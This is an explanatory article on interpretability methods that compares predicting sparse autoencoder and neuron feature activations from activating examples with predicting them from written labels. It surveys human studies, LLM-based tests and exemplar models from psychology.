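# Predicting neural network feature activations from examples instead of written labels

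## Features, activating examples and written labels

Predicting feature activations from examples tests whether a person or an AI model can learn what some part of a neural network responds to. The person or model, called the observer, sees a few inputs, each marked with whether it activates that part, and then predicts whether other inputs will. In the more common test, someone reads the examples and writes a short label for what they have in common, and the observer makes predictions from the label alone. Both tests belong to interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a network's internal quantities represent.

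A feature is a quantity computed inside a network that takes a value, called its activation, on each input. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a feature has a separate activation at every token. In an image model, it often has one for each small patch of the picture. Researchers say that a feature fires when its activation rises above zero, or above a threshold they have set. This definition doesn't require a feature to mean anything, and it is an open question whether a feature's activation varies with something a person would recognise.

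### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious candidate for a feature is the output of a single neuron, one of the many small units in a layer of the network. Some neurons track one thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and a neuron in a vision model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

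The leading explanation for this is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than its layer has dimensions, so the concepts have to share neurons (Zhang and Wang, 2026, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*). For example, if each concept activates a different pair of neurons in a four-neuron layer, the layer can represent six concepts, and each neuron fires for three unrelated ones. An observer can still identify a concept from all four neurons, provided that concepts rarely occur together. If two concepts activate all four neurons at once, there are three ways to split them into pairs, and the observer can only guess which two concepts are present.

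A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the sharing. It is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of a layer in the first. Write $\phi(x)$ for the list of neuron activations that the layer produces on input $x$. The autoencoder computes $m$ new quantities from it, where $m$ is much larger than the number of neurons, and then tries to rebuild the original list from them:

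$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(\phi(x) - b_d) + b_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat{\phi}(x) = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here training adjusts $W$, $b_e$, $b_d$ and the directions $d_i$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training rewards a rebuilt list $\hat{\phi}(x)$ that is close to the original, and it also pushes most of the $f_i(x)$ to be exactly zero on any given input. The autoencoder therefore has to find recurring ingredients that are each absent from most inputs but account for a lot when present. Each $f_i$ is then a feature, and $f_i(x)$ is its activation on $x$. The features come without names because no one specifies the ingredients in advance.

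In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a one-layer language model. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, they extracted more than 4,000 features from 512 neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One of the features they found tracks the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic, it fires on the bridge's name in English and on discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and features like it also respond to pictures. The label "the Golden Gate Bridge" describes such a feature almost completely.

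Image features can be harder to label. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the patch representations of vision models and found two features that fire on nearly identical images, in nearly identical places. To tell the features apart, they turned each one up and down inside the model and decoded the altered representation into a picture. Changing one feature altered whether a visual pattern appeared, and changing the other altered how dense the pattern was. A person labelling the two features from their most strongly activating images would probably have given both the same label.

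A sparse autoencoder also does not guarantee that each feature is one sensible concept. In a study by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, an expert found a feature that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature.

### From activating inputs to a score

An autoencoder can have hundreds of thousands of features, sometimes millions, so people cannot read through them one at a time. The standard method for labeling them automatically comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to write and grade labels for the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 XL. Researchers have since applied the method to autoencoder features with few changes.

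Labeling a feature begins with a search for inputs that activate it. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability*, a class write-up of the method, that Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL over 50,000 pieces of text and kept the 20 that most activated each neuron. Strongly activating text gave better labels than random text. However, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) found in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that labels based only on the top examples tend to be crisp but to miss the feature's weaker activations, while labels based on the whole range of activations can become too vague to be useful.

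Next, a language model reads these inputs, with the activations marked, and writes the label. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature whose activating fragments include "will contractively return", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The model's label begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and then mentions return and reversal.

The label then goes to a second model, or to a fresh copy of the same one, which has not seen the examples. This model, the observer, is a label-conditioned simulator because it has only the label to work from. It predicts activations on held-out items, which are inputs that were not used to write the label. For the "return" feature, the observer should predict that the feature activates on a fragment containing the word "regression" but not on one about a baritone named Christopher Dylan. In the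 original version, the observer gives a number from 0 to 10 for every token.

Last comes the comparison with the truth. If $s_t$ is the predicted activation at token $t$ and $a_t$ the real one, with averages $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{a}$, the score is the correlation between the two:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

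A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 means that the two have no linear relationship. Most neurons fire rarely, so a random sample of text may contain very few activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and randomly chosen text, as Atkinson and Feucht describe.

Later researchers mostly simplified the observer's task. In the variant that Paulo and colleagues call detection, the observer only says whether a whole passage activates the feature. They reason that an autoencoder feature is inactive on all but a tiny fraction of text, so knowing when it fires matters more than knowing how strongly. EleutherAI, the research group behind that work, had pointed out in 2024 that the correlation score is too lenient on labels that are too broad. Suppose a feature fires on "stop"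 only after "don't" or "won't". An observer given the label "the word stop" can mark every "stop" and still get a high correlation, at least when the held-out text has few other uses of "stop". Detection has a similar problem when the non-activating passages are picked at random, because few of them will contain "stop" at all. The simpler tests spread partly because they were cheaper. EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features with its method would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

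The first results were poor. Bills and colleagues labelled all 307,200 neurons, but according to OpenAI's announcement, just over 1,000 of the labels scored 0.8 or more and the vast majority scored badly. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4's labels captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons, under 2% of the total.

### What a low score can mean

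Those numbers partly reflect the neurons themselves. A feature may be incoherent, with no common thread among the inputs that activate it. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are the standard example, though incoherence is a matter of degree. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. A label that named both would predict its activations well, but a feature with twenty unrelated triggers, or with triggers that change from one sample of text to the next, would be harder to predict from a label.

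But the label may be at fault instead. *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) describes a feature that fires on the expression "under someone's belt" but was labeled "belt". A person would understand the feature in seconds, but the label would lead an observer to expect it to fire on mentions of belts as clothing.

Even when a label is good, the observer may apply it badly. EleutherAI gave the same labels to scoring models of different sizes and got different scores. Puri and colleagues asked several models to rate how clearly a text expressed the concept in a label, then compared their ratings with GPT-4o's. Of the texts that GPT-4o rated as clear cases, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model agreed on 92.6% and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 20.9%. GPT-4o's ratings can also be wrong, but a gap that large has little to do with the features.

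All three causes were at work in the original study. GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did and was also a worse observer. Bills and colleagues also tried replacing single neurons with combinations of neurons. They started from random combinations within one layer and repeatedly adjusted each combination so that its activations better matched a label. The combinations scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's single neurons. This overstates the gain, because they tuned the combinations to raise the same score they reported. Still, the same models wrote and applied the labels in both cases, so the units themselves must account for a good part of the difference.

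Nobody can tell from one feature's score of, say, 0.2 which cause is behind it. Kim and colleagues built their system to address this problem. Three interpretability researchers used it to sort all 16,384 features of an autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 9B, reading the activating examples beside labels from three different models. Each spent about two hours judging a small share by hand, and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest. Roughly half of the features were classed as well explained. Most of the others, over 7,000 features in each researcher's sorting, were classed as firing on examples with no pattern. Far fewer were classed as cases where the labels had missed something visible in the examples.

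That looks like a clear answer, that most of the blame lies with the features. I would not lean on it too heavily.

The extended judgements agreed poorly with a more careful relabelling of 233 features, scoring between 0.23 and 0.29 on a scale where 1 is full agreement, while the researchers' own hand judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65. Researchers call a feature a jumble when they see no pattern in the examples and the label writers disagree. A feature that follows a real regularity would therefore also be called a jumble if neither the researchers nor the label writers could put that regularity into words. OpenAI raised this possibility in 2023, noting that some neurons might represent single concepts that people "don't understand or have words for".

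A feature's score also depends a good deal on which activating examples are drawn. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. For the correlation score on a small language model, the random draw of activating examples alone accounted for 59% of the variance, and the design of the autoencoder for less than 7%. Any fair test of whether a label is responsible for a poor score therefore has to hold the examples fixed.

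An exemplar-conditioned simulator is an observer that predicts a feature's activations from examples alone, without a written label. EleutherAI illustrates its method with three fragments that activate one feature: "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". Most English speakers who read these would expect the feature to fire on "under the weather" too, and they wouldn't need to decide whether to call the phrases idioms, clichés or figures of speech. A bad label can't lower the simulator's score, but an incoherent feature or a weak observer still can. Does the simulator predict held-out activations better than an observer given only a label written from the same examples? Where it does, did the label writer miss something that a better sentence would have captured, or does the feature follow a pattern that no short sentence describes?

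## How a simulator works from examples alone

The notation below specifies what the observer sees, because small differences there can change the result of comparing examples with a label. Let $f$ be a feature and $f(x)$ its activation on an input $x$. The observer gets a set $E^+$ of examples on which the feature fires and, in some tests, a set $E^-$ on which it does not. Together they form $E$. A label writer, usually a language model, reads $E$ and writes a label $L$.

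For a held-out item $x$, the exemplar-conditioned simulator makes a prediction $s(x \mid E)$ and the label-conditioned simulator makes a prediction $s(x \mid L)$, where the bar means "given". A prediction can be a probability, a strength from 0 to 10 or a plain yes or no. Now choose a score $Q$ that compares predictions with the true activations over a set of held-out items, such as the share of correct answers. The example-label gap is

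$$G = Q\big(s(\cdot \mid E)\big) - Q\big(s(\cdot \mid L)\big).$$

If an observer gets 80% of the items right from the exemplars and 70% from the label, the gap $G$ is 10 percentage points. The comparison is evidence-matched when the label writer saw exactly the exemplars in $E$. The label then adds no evidence about the feature beyond the exemplars, but it can still help if the writer noticed a pattern that the observer would overlook, so $G$ can be negative. $G$ also depends on the observer. A stronger model might learn more from the same exemplars or apply the same label more carefully, which would change $G$ for the same feature.

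### What the observer has to answer

In a two-way forced choice, the observer studies the exemplars and then picks which of two new items activates the feature. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran this test with people in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Their features were feature maps in the image classifier Inception V1, each the output of one filter across the whole picture. In the fullest version, nine images that strongly activated the feature map appeared on one side of the screen, nine that barely activated it on the other, and two new photographs in the middle. The participant clicked on one of the new photographs, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learned which photograph was right.

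Borowski and colleagues took one of the two photographs from the very top of the feature map's activation range and the other from the very bottom, because they wanted to know the best that people could do with such exemplars. Accuracy would presumably be lower on less extreme photographs.

A forced choice only requires the observer to rank items. If the observer compares every activating item with every non-activating one, the share of correct choices equals the AUROC, the probability that a random activating item gets a higher prediction than a random non-activating one. An observer who thinks nearly everything activates the feature can still score 100% by ranking every activating item above every non-activating one. On ordinary text, where most features are inactive nearly all the time, the same observer would raise many false alarms.

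In preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly (2024) described two tests for autoencoder features, with the language model Claude 3 Haiku as the observer. In the sort evaluation, the model reads text fragments that strongly activate one feature, fragments that strongly activate another, and a new fragment. It decides which of the two features the new fragment is more likely to activate. Each fragment comes with its most active tokens and their activations.

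Suppose one feature's fragments are "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", and the other's are "will contractively return" and "were forced to retreat". If the new fragment is "under the weather", almost anyone will match it to the first feature. The choice would be much harder if the other feature fired on proverbs. The rival feature's examples serve as $E^-$, so the choice of rival largely determines how hard the test is. Lindsey and colleagues had the hard case in mind, since autoencoders often contain clusters of features that look alike but fire in different contexts. But one of the measures they settled on for comparing autoencoders was the sort test with randomly chosen pairs, because it tracked the autoencoders' training loss, which they already trusted as a sign of better features. A feature can pass the random-pair version even if nobody could say where its boundary lies.

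The contrastive evaluation tests the boundary between text that activates a feature and similar text that doesn't. Lindsey and colleagues often found, for example, that a "flower" feature would fire on a description of one flower but not another. To measure how common this was, they started from a list of concepts, including photosynthesis, sarcasm, a beached whale and imbalanced parentheses in code. For each concept, a language model wrote one sentence that involved it and another that did not but was otherwise as similar as possible. For the beached whale, the pair might be "The children found a whale lying on the sand" and "The children saw a whale swimming past the sand". The observer then saw examples of a feature that fired on only one of the two sentences and had to say which one.

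The non-activating sentence is a matched negative, so similar to the activating one that the general topic doesn't give the answer away. Because each pair is designed to differ in something that has a name, the test probably favours features that track nameable things. The score also depends on how trials are averaged. Lindsey and colleagues reported both plain accuracy and a version that weights each trial by the feature's activation on the sentence, as a share of the feature's maximum, so a trial at 80% of the maximum counts four times as much as a trial at 20%.

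Both tests tell the model that "each neuron activates for a specific concept" and ask it to think step by step before answering. A model that follows these instructions may well write its own label, then apply it with the examples still in its prompt. This is fine for learning whether the feature is predictable, but it makes the example-label gap a less clear measure of what is lost by putting the feature into words, because the simulator given examples is also using words. Asking for an answer without the reasoning would help, though a model might still settle on a rule without writing it down.

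A 2025 paper on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread later applied both tests to transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce a layer's output from its input. Transcoder features scored well above the network's own neurons.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, removed the separate exemplars. In their intruder detection test, the observer reads five 32-token passages, four of which activate the feature, and has to pick out the intruder that does not. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. The four activating passages come from the same decile (tenth) of the feature's activation range, so they are about equally strong. The final score averages accuracy over the deciles. Paulo and Belrose also tried a version in which all five passages activate the feature and the intruder comes from a different decile, to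 test whether the strength of an activation carries any meaning.

The observer isn't told which passages activate the feature, so it has to judge each of the five by comparing it with the other four. When the passage is an activating one, those four include the intruder. The score therefore depends on how similar a feature's examples are to each other as much as on whether anyone could predict its activations. Suppose a feature fires on some weather reports but not on most others, for no reason a reader could see. Its four passages would all be weather reports and the intruder probably would not, so the feature would score very well despite being unpredictable. The opposite can happen with the feature that fires on both Socrates and Los Angeles. If the observer saw two passages about each and an intruder about tennis, there would be no clear majority. With ten marked exemplars, the same observer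 would have little trouble.

The raw accuracies are also hard to compare because the tasks have different chance levels. An accuracy of 60% is halfway from guessing to a perfect score in intruder detection, but only a fifth of the way in a forced choice.

### Simulators with no language model

When a language model predicts activations well from examples, it is hard to know what it relied on. Simulators that follow a fixed rule predict less accurately but are easier to understand, and they show how well simple resemblance or word matching can predict activations.

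Paulo and Belrose's example embedding score uses resemblance. A small network called an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that passages with similar content get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures the similarity, with 1 meaning that they point the same way. For a new passage $q$, and $N$ exemplars of each kind, the prediction is

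$$\Delta(q) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{e \in E^+} \cos(q, e) \;-\; \sum_{e \in E^-} \cos(q, e)\right).$$

If $q$ has similarities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 to three activating exemplars and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to three non-activating ones, then $\Delta(q) = 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$. Paulo and Belrose compute this for an activating passage and, with the signs reversed, for a non-activating one. They repeat it over many draws of exemplars and report the AUROC. The method takes little compute because the embedding model has only 22 million parameters. When they used it to tell strong activations of a feature from weaker ones, the scores were mostly close to chance. They suspect that the method understates how interpretable features are, because the embedding model is small, embeds the whole passage and probably can't interpret the marks around the activating tokens.

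The formula has a second weakness, which a better embedding model might not fix. Averaging the cosines gives the same result as scaling the exemplars to equal length, averaging them, and comparing $q$ with the average. The prediction therefore depends on the exemplars only through the average of each set. For the Socrates and Los Angeles feature, the average activating exemplar lies somewhere between ancient philosophy and California. A passage about Socrates might have a similarity of 0.9 to half of the activating exemplars and 0.1 to the other half, which averages 0.5. A passage about neither subject, with a similarity of 0.5 to all of them, would get the same average.

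Neuron2Graph, presented in *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), turns the passages that strongly activate a neuron into a searchable tree of tokens in four steps. It keeps the passages separate and looks for exact matches.

1. Prune. The program finds the token with the highest activation in a passage and deletes everything around it. It then adds the preceding tokens back one at a time until the neuron's activation on that token is at least half of what it was. A passage of 1,024 tokens may shrink to a few words.
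2. Find the tokens that matter. The program blanks out each remaining token in turn. The importance of a token is $1 - a_{\text{masked}}/a$, where $a$ is the activation with the token present and $a_{\text{masked}}$ the activation without it. If blanking a word takes the activation from 4 to 1, the word's importance is 0.75.
3. Augment. A small language model proposes likely substitutes for each important token, and the program runs the network on the altered passages to see how the neuron responds. In the later version of the method, it keeps the passages that still produce at least half of the activation.
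4. Build the tree. The top layer holds the tokens on which the neuron fires. Below each one come the tokens that have to precede it, reading backwards, with wildcards where the word doesn't matter. The end of each path stores the activation as a share of the neuron's maximum.

To predict activations on new text, the program looks up each token in the top layer, then checks the preceding tokens, working backwards. If they match a complete path, it outputs the stored value, and otherwise it outputs zero. One neuron's tree requires the words "category: reptiles" and, some way before them, the ending "idae", as in Gekkonidae, the gecko family. A neuron with several unrelated triggers often has a tree with several disconnected parts. Foote and colleagues show one with separate branches for Dutch, English and Swedish phrases, which could not be meaningfully averaged.

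*N2G* tested 50 random neurons from each layer of a six-layer language model. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) then ran the method on every neuron in the model, which took about 48 hours on one graphics processor. Precision is the share of predicted firings that are real, and recall is the share of real firings that the tree predicts. In the first layer, precision averaged 0.67 and recall 0.84. By the last layer, they had fallen to 0.38 and 0.68. The smaller test's first-layer figures were slightly higher (0.74 and 0.85) and declined in the same way.

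Two simpler predictors serve as baselines for these numbers. The first predicts an activation for any token that activated the neuron in the training passages. In the first layer it had a recall of 0.89 but a precision of only 0.45, because it ignores context. The second also requires the five preceding tokens to match, which gave a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.13. The tree does better overall than either because it adjusts the amount of context to each neuron.

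These results, from 2023, come from favourable conditions. Foote and colleagues took the 20 passages that most activated each neuron, built the tree from ten and tested it on the other ten, so the data included few weak activations. They also chose a model whose design discourages neurons from responding to several unrelated things. Neuron2Graph also uses more information than $E$ contains, because steps 1 to 3 all run the network on inputs that the program creates. For a fair comparison with predictions from a label, the label writer would need the results of those runs too.

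### The generalized context model

A tree of tokens fails when a new passage uses a word that neither the exemplars nor the substitutes contain. Psychologists have long used a model that stores every exemplar, as the tree does, but allows for degrees of resemblance. This is Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model, from 1986, which describes how people sort things into categories that they have learned from examples. Applied to a feature, it gives

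$$P(\text{fires} \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{e \in E^+} \exp(-c\, d(x,e))}{\sum_{e \in E^+} \exp(-c\, d(x,e)) + \sum_{e \in E^-} \exp(-c\, d(x,e))}.$$

Here $d(x,e)$ is the distance between the new item and an exemplar, and $c$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Suppose $c = 2$ and the new item lies at distances 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 from three activating exemplars and 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 from three non-activating ones. The similarities to the activating exemplars are $e^{-0.4} = 0.67$, $e^{-1} = 0.37$ and $e^{-1.2} = 0.30$, which sum to 1.34. The similarities to the non-activating exemplars are 0.14, 0.09 and 0.05, which sum to 0.28. The model's prediction is $1.34 / (1.34 + 0.28)$, or about 0.83.

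The nearest exemplar contributes half of the 1.34. This is the main difference from the embedding score, which is an average, so no exemplar counts for more than its share. With this simulator, one close match to a Socrates passage can be enough for a high prediction, even if the Los Angeles passages are far away.

The prediction depends on $c$. With $c = 1$ the same distances give 0.69, and with $c = 5$ they give 0.98. *Prototype or Exemplar Representations in the 5/5 Category Learning Task* describes another parameter, which makes the model's responses more decisive by raising each sum to a power. Squaring both sums in the example moves the prediction from 0.83 to 0.96. Psychologists set such parameters by fitting the model to people's answers. A researcher with only a few exemplars of a feature could instead choose $c$ by hiding each exemplar in turn, predicting it from the rest, and keeping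 the value that gives the best predictions.

The distance measure matters more than either parameter. It usually adds up the differences between two items on several dimensions, each weighted by how much attention the observer pays to it. The feature mentioned earlier fires on "station", "static" and "Stanford". If distance reflects meaning, these words are far apart and the model predicts badly. If it reflects spelling, they are close together, but so is "state", on which the feature apparently doesn't fire. The model can then get "state" right only if the non-activating exemplars include something very similar. Distances can also come from another AI model. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) derives a similarity space from a model that handles pictures and text, then applies the generalized context model to it to predict how people sorted 120 igneous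 rocks into ten categories.

The formula also has a statistical interpretation. *End-to-end Deep Prototype and Exemplar Models for Predicting Human Behavior* (2020) treats an exemplar model as a kernel density estimate, which places a small hump of probability on each known example and adds up the humps to estimate where the category lies. On this reading, the proportion of activating exemplars is also an estimate of how often the feature fires. Three exemplars of each kind imply that it fires on half of all inputs, which is far too often for almost any autoencoder feature. With ten times as many non-activating exemplars at the same distances, the prediction in the example falls from 0.83 to 0.33. This change would affect any yes-or-no test but not a forced choice, because the ranking of different items would stay the same.

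### With activating exemplars only

In many tests, the observer sees only inputs that activate the feature. Without the non-activating exemplars, the formula in the example becomes $1.34 / 1.34 = 1$. It gives 1 for every other item too, however different from the exemplars, so it can't predict which items activate the feature.

This leaves only the numerator, the summed similarity to the activating exemplars. Psychologists use summed similarity to model recognition, where people study a list of things and then judge whether a new thing was on it. *A multidimensional-scaling study of images from diverse everyday-object categories* tested 226 people, who studied 234 images and then saw 486, a mix of old and new. The model gives each image a "familiarity", which is its summed similarity to all the studied images. A simulator can likewise rank inputs by their familiarity to the activating exemplars.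 Suppose a second item lies at distances 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 from the three activating exemplars. Its sum is 0.32, against 1.34 for the first item, so the first is more likely to activate the feature, though neither sum is enough to tell whether the feature actually fires.

The simulator can turn the sums into something like probabilities by dividing each by the largest sum among the test items, as in *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning* (2023). The first item then gets 1 and the second 0.24. But the item with the largest sum always gets 1, even if the feature fires on none of the items. A forced choice avoids this problem because the simulator knows that one of two items activates the feature and only has to compare them. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) adapts the exemplar model to such a case, in which the learner knows a single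 category and faces two test objects. If the simulator divides the first item's sum by the total of the two, it chooses that item with a probability of $1.34/(1.34 + 0.32)$, or 0.81. So a forced choice is a fair test of a simulator that has seen only activating exemplars, but a low score on a yes-or-no test may only mean that it couldn't know how large a sum should count as a yes.

People may also get more information from activating exemplars than summed similarity uses. Each new exemplar adds to every item's sum, so a simulator with a fixed cut-off accepts more items as exemplars accumulate. *Is Generalization General?* contrasts this with a Bayesian theory by Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths, which predicts that more exemplars narrow generalisation. Suppose the observer sees twenty passages for the feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If the feature fired on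 every "stop", some of the twenty would probably lack the negation, so each passage makes the narrow reading more convincing. Summed similarity cannot use the absence of passages with a plain "stop" as evidence. Experiments have found that generalisation broadens with more exemplars in some settings and narrows in others. Hendrickson and colleagues, whose work the paper discusses, concluded that generalising from one category is a different kind of problem from generalising from two.

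### Choices that move the score

Most published tests show the observer the inputs that activate a feature most strongly. The observer may then miss what the weaker activations have in common, as can happen with labels written from top examples. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) ran the sort evaluation in two ways, with ten excerpts for each feature. One version showed the ten strongest. The other sorted the feature's excerpts by peak activation, split them into ten equal groups and drew one from each, so the observer also saw weak activations. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, accuracy was up to 20% higher for passages from the strongest decile than for those from the weakest. The held-out items should also range from weak to strong, because a test on strong items alone could not show that the feature responds to something different at low strength.

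Randomly sampling exemplars also adds noise to the scores. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this noise for label-based scores by drawing ten sequences from the 100 that most activated each feature, doing this five times, and writing a new label after each draw. The noise in exemplar-conditioned scores needs to be measured the same way, since the simulator predicts directly from the exemplars.

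A test uses non-activating items both as exemplars, which show where the feature stops, and as held-out items, which check whether the observer has understood it. In both roles, it matters whether the items are random or matched. In the generalized context model, moving the three non-activating exemplars out to distances of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.5, as might happen if they were random text, raises the first item's prediction from 0.83 to 0.97. The second item, which only loosely resembles the activating exemplars, gets 0.90 if it is equally far from the non-activating ones. Distant non-activating exemplars therefore make the simulator predict activation for almost anything roughly similar to the activating exemplars. Random held-out items don't reveal this mistake, just as they don't reveal that a label is too broad.

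Paulo and Belrose use passages that activate some other feature as intruders. This requirement excludes very few passages, because their autoencoders use up to 32 features on every token. Gu and colleagues use a much stricter method, pairing images that a vision model represents almost identically but that differ sharply in the feature's activation.

Highlighting tells the observer which token, or which part of a picture, the feature responded to. Without it, many things in a 32-token passage could explain the activation. Paulo and Belrose highlight the activating tokens in the genuine passages and, so that the intruder doesn't stand out, highlight a similar number of random tokens in it. The intruder can still stand out. If the highlighted tokens in four passages are all verbs, and those in the fifth are a comma and "the", the observer can find the intruder without any idea of what the feature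 responds to. In an evidence-matched comparison, the label writer has to see the same highlights as the observer.

The number of exemplars also matters. Borowski and colleagues found that people chose correctly 73% of the time after seeing one strongly activating photograph, and 91% of the time after seeing nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones. Showing more strongly activating photographs and adding weakly activating ones each tended to help on its own. Three participants said the weakly activating images had played an important part in their decisions.

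More exemplars also give the observer more text to read. With ten excerpts of up to 40 tokens each, it may have to read 400 tokens for every feature it judges, and twice that in the sort evaluation, whereas a label might take 20 tokens.

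## What people and models predict from examples alone

The earliest evidence comes from a study of image models that set out to answer a different question. Borowski and colleagues wanted to know whether feature visualization helps people understand a network. Feature visualization starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to make the image activate a feature as strongly as possible. Such images are common in the literature on image models, but nobody had checked whether a person who studies them can predict what a feature in the middle of the network will do. Borowski and colleagues used ordinary photographs that strongly activate the same feature as a baseline.

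Photographs helped people predict activations more than synthetic pictures did. In the main experiment, ten people who knew the field judged 45 feature maps from Inception V1 by picking which of two new photographs activated each one more. They chose correctly 82% of the time after studying synthetic pictures and 92% of the time after studying photographs. With photographs they also answered about 3.7 seconds faster and were more often confident in their answers. Without any reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

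A second experiment with 23 people, 13 of them new to neural networks, gave nearly the same result for photographs and a lower one for synthetic pictures (72%). The newcomers heard only that the reference images were the "favorite images" of a computer program. They did about as well as the experts, so people don't seem to need knowledge of neural networks to make these predictions.

Borowski and colleagues also looked at which feature maps people found easy. Reference images for the easy ones tended to share a clear object part or shape. Those for the hard ones varied widely, matched no human concept, or left it unclear which of several resemblances counted. Even so, Borowski and colleagues were "often surprised that participants identified the correct image" and could not say how the participants had done it. Four participants said their first gut feeling about the synthetic pictures was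 more reliable than later thought. This is only a few people's impression, but it fits the idea that an observer can use examples without first turning them into a rule.

The 92% is a best case because one test photograph always came from the 110 most strongly activating in a set of 50,000 and the other from the 20 weakest.

### When the test photographs are less extreme

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the same forced-choice task on a much larger scale. They recruited more than 1,900 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and tested 767 features in nine image models. After they removed careless or repeat participants, 76,000 of about 130,000 answers remained, with 30 people judging each feature.

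A later study tested whether larger models have features that are easier to predict. Its smallest model, GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1), had 6.8 million parameters and its largest had 89 million. The training sets ranged from about a million images to 400 million. The study found no practically relevant effect of size. People scored about 80% with photographs for all nine models, and they scored lower on two of the newer designs than on GoogLeNet. The drop from the earlier 92% may partly reflect the move from a supervised laboratory to crowd work, and from a single model to many.

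Difficulty varied far more between features within one model than between models, and Zimmermann and colleagues looked for properties that would distinguish easy features from hard ones. They tried how concentrated a feature's activation is in one part of the image and how rarely the feature responds strongly, but neither helped much. The second result is a little surprising, because researchers train sparse autoencoders to have rarely active features partly in the hope that such features will be easier to interpret.

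A harder version of the test, run on two of the models, kept the same reference photographs but took the strongly activating test photograph from the 99th percentile, meaning that it activated the feature more than 99% of images did. Accuracy dropped steeply, and with synthetic reference pictures it fell almost to chance. With reference photographs, it fell further when the test photographs came from the 95th percentile, and again at the 85th.

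A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the feature strongly, since only 10,000 images in a set of a million would activate it more. Yet people who had studied the most strongly activating examples could not reliably recognise a photograph at that percentile. Features that people found easy in the original test were not reliably easy in the harder one, so a high score on extreme photographs is a poor guide to how well people would predict the feature in general.

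One explanation is that the most activating photographs mislead people. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to feathers. Its most activating photographs would probably show birds, so an observer could not tell whether it responds to feathers, beaks, claws or blue sky. Someone who guessed "birds" would do very well on extreme test photographs but would make mistakes on less extreme ones, which might show a feathered hat.

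Another possibility is that the feature responds to different things at different strengths, which would make the harder test unfair. Zimmermann and colleagues checked this by plotting the activations of 15 features. A separate cluster of strong activations would appear as a second hump at the high end, but they found one hump that tapered off smoothly. This makes an abrupt change of meaning less likely, though a single hump could still contain a gradual change, or two kinds of image that activate the feature about equally.

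### Replacing the people with a similarity measure

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 features with people would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) therefore built an automatic observer in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. It uses DreamSim, an image-similarity model that its developers tuned to match people's judgements of how alike two pictures look.

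The calculation starts from the quantity $\Delta(q)$ used in the example embedding score, which is a test photograph's average similarity to the activating references minus its average similarity to the non-activating ones. If $q^+$ is the strongly activating test photograph and $q^-$ the other, the probability of a correct choice is

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

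If the two photographs have the same $\Delta$, $p = 0.5$, which is chance. If $\Delta(q^+) = 0.3$, $\Delta(q^-) = -0.1$ and $\alpha = 5$, $p = \sigma(2) = 0.88$. The feature's score is the average of $p$ over 20 such trials. The only number to set is $\alpha$, which Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel chose using 5% of the features that people had judged.

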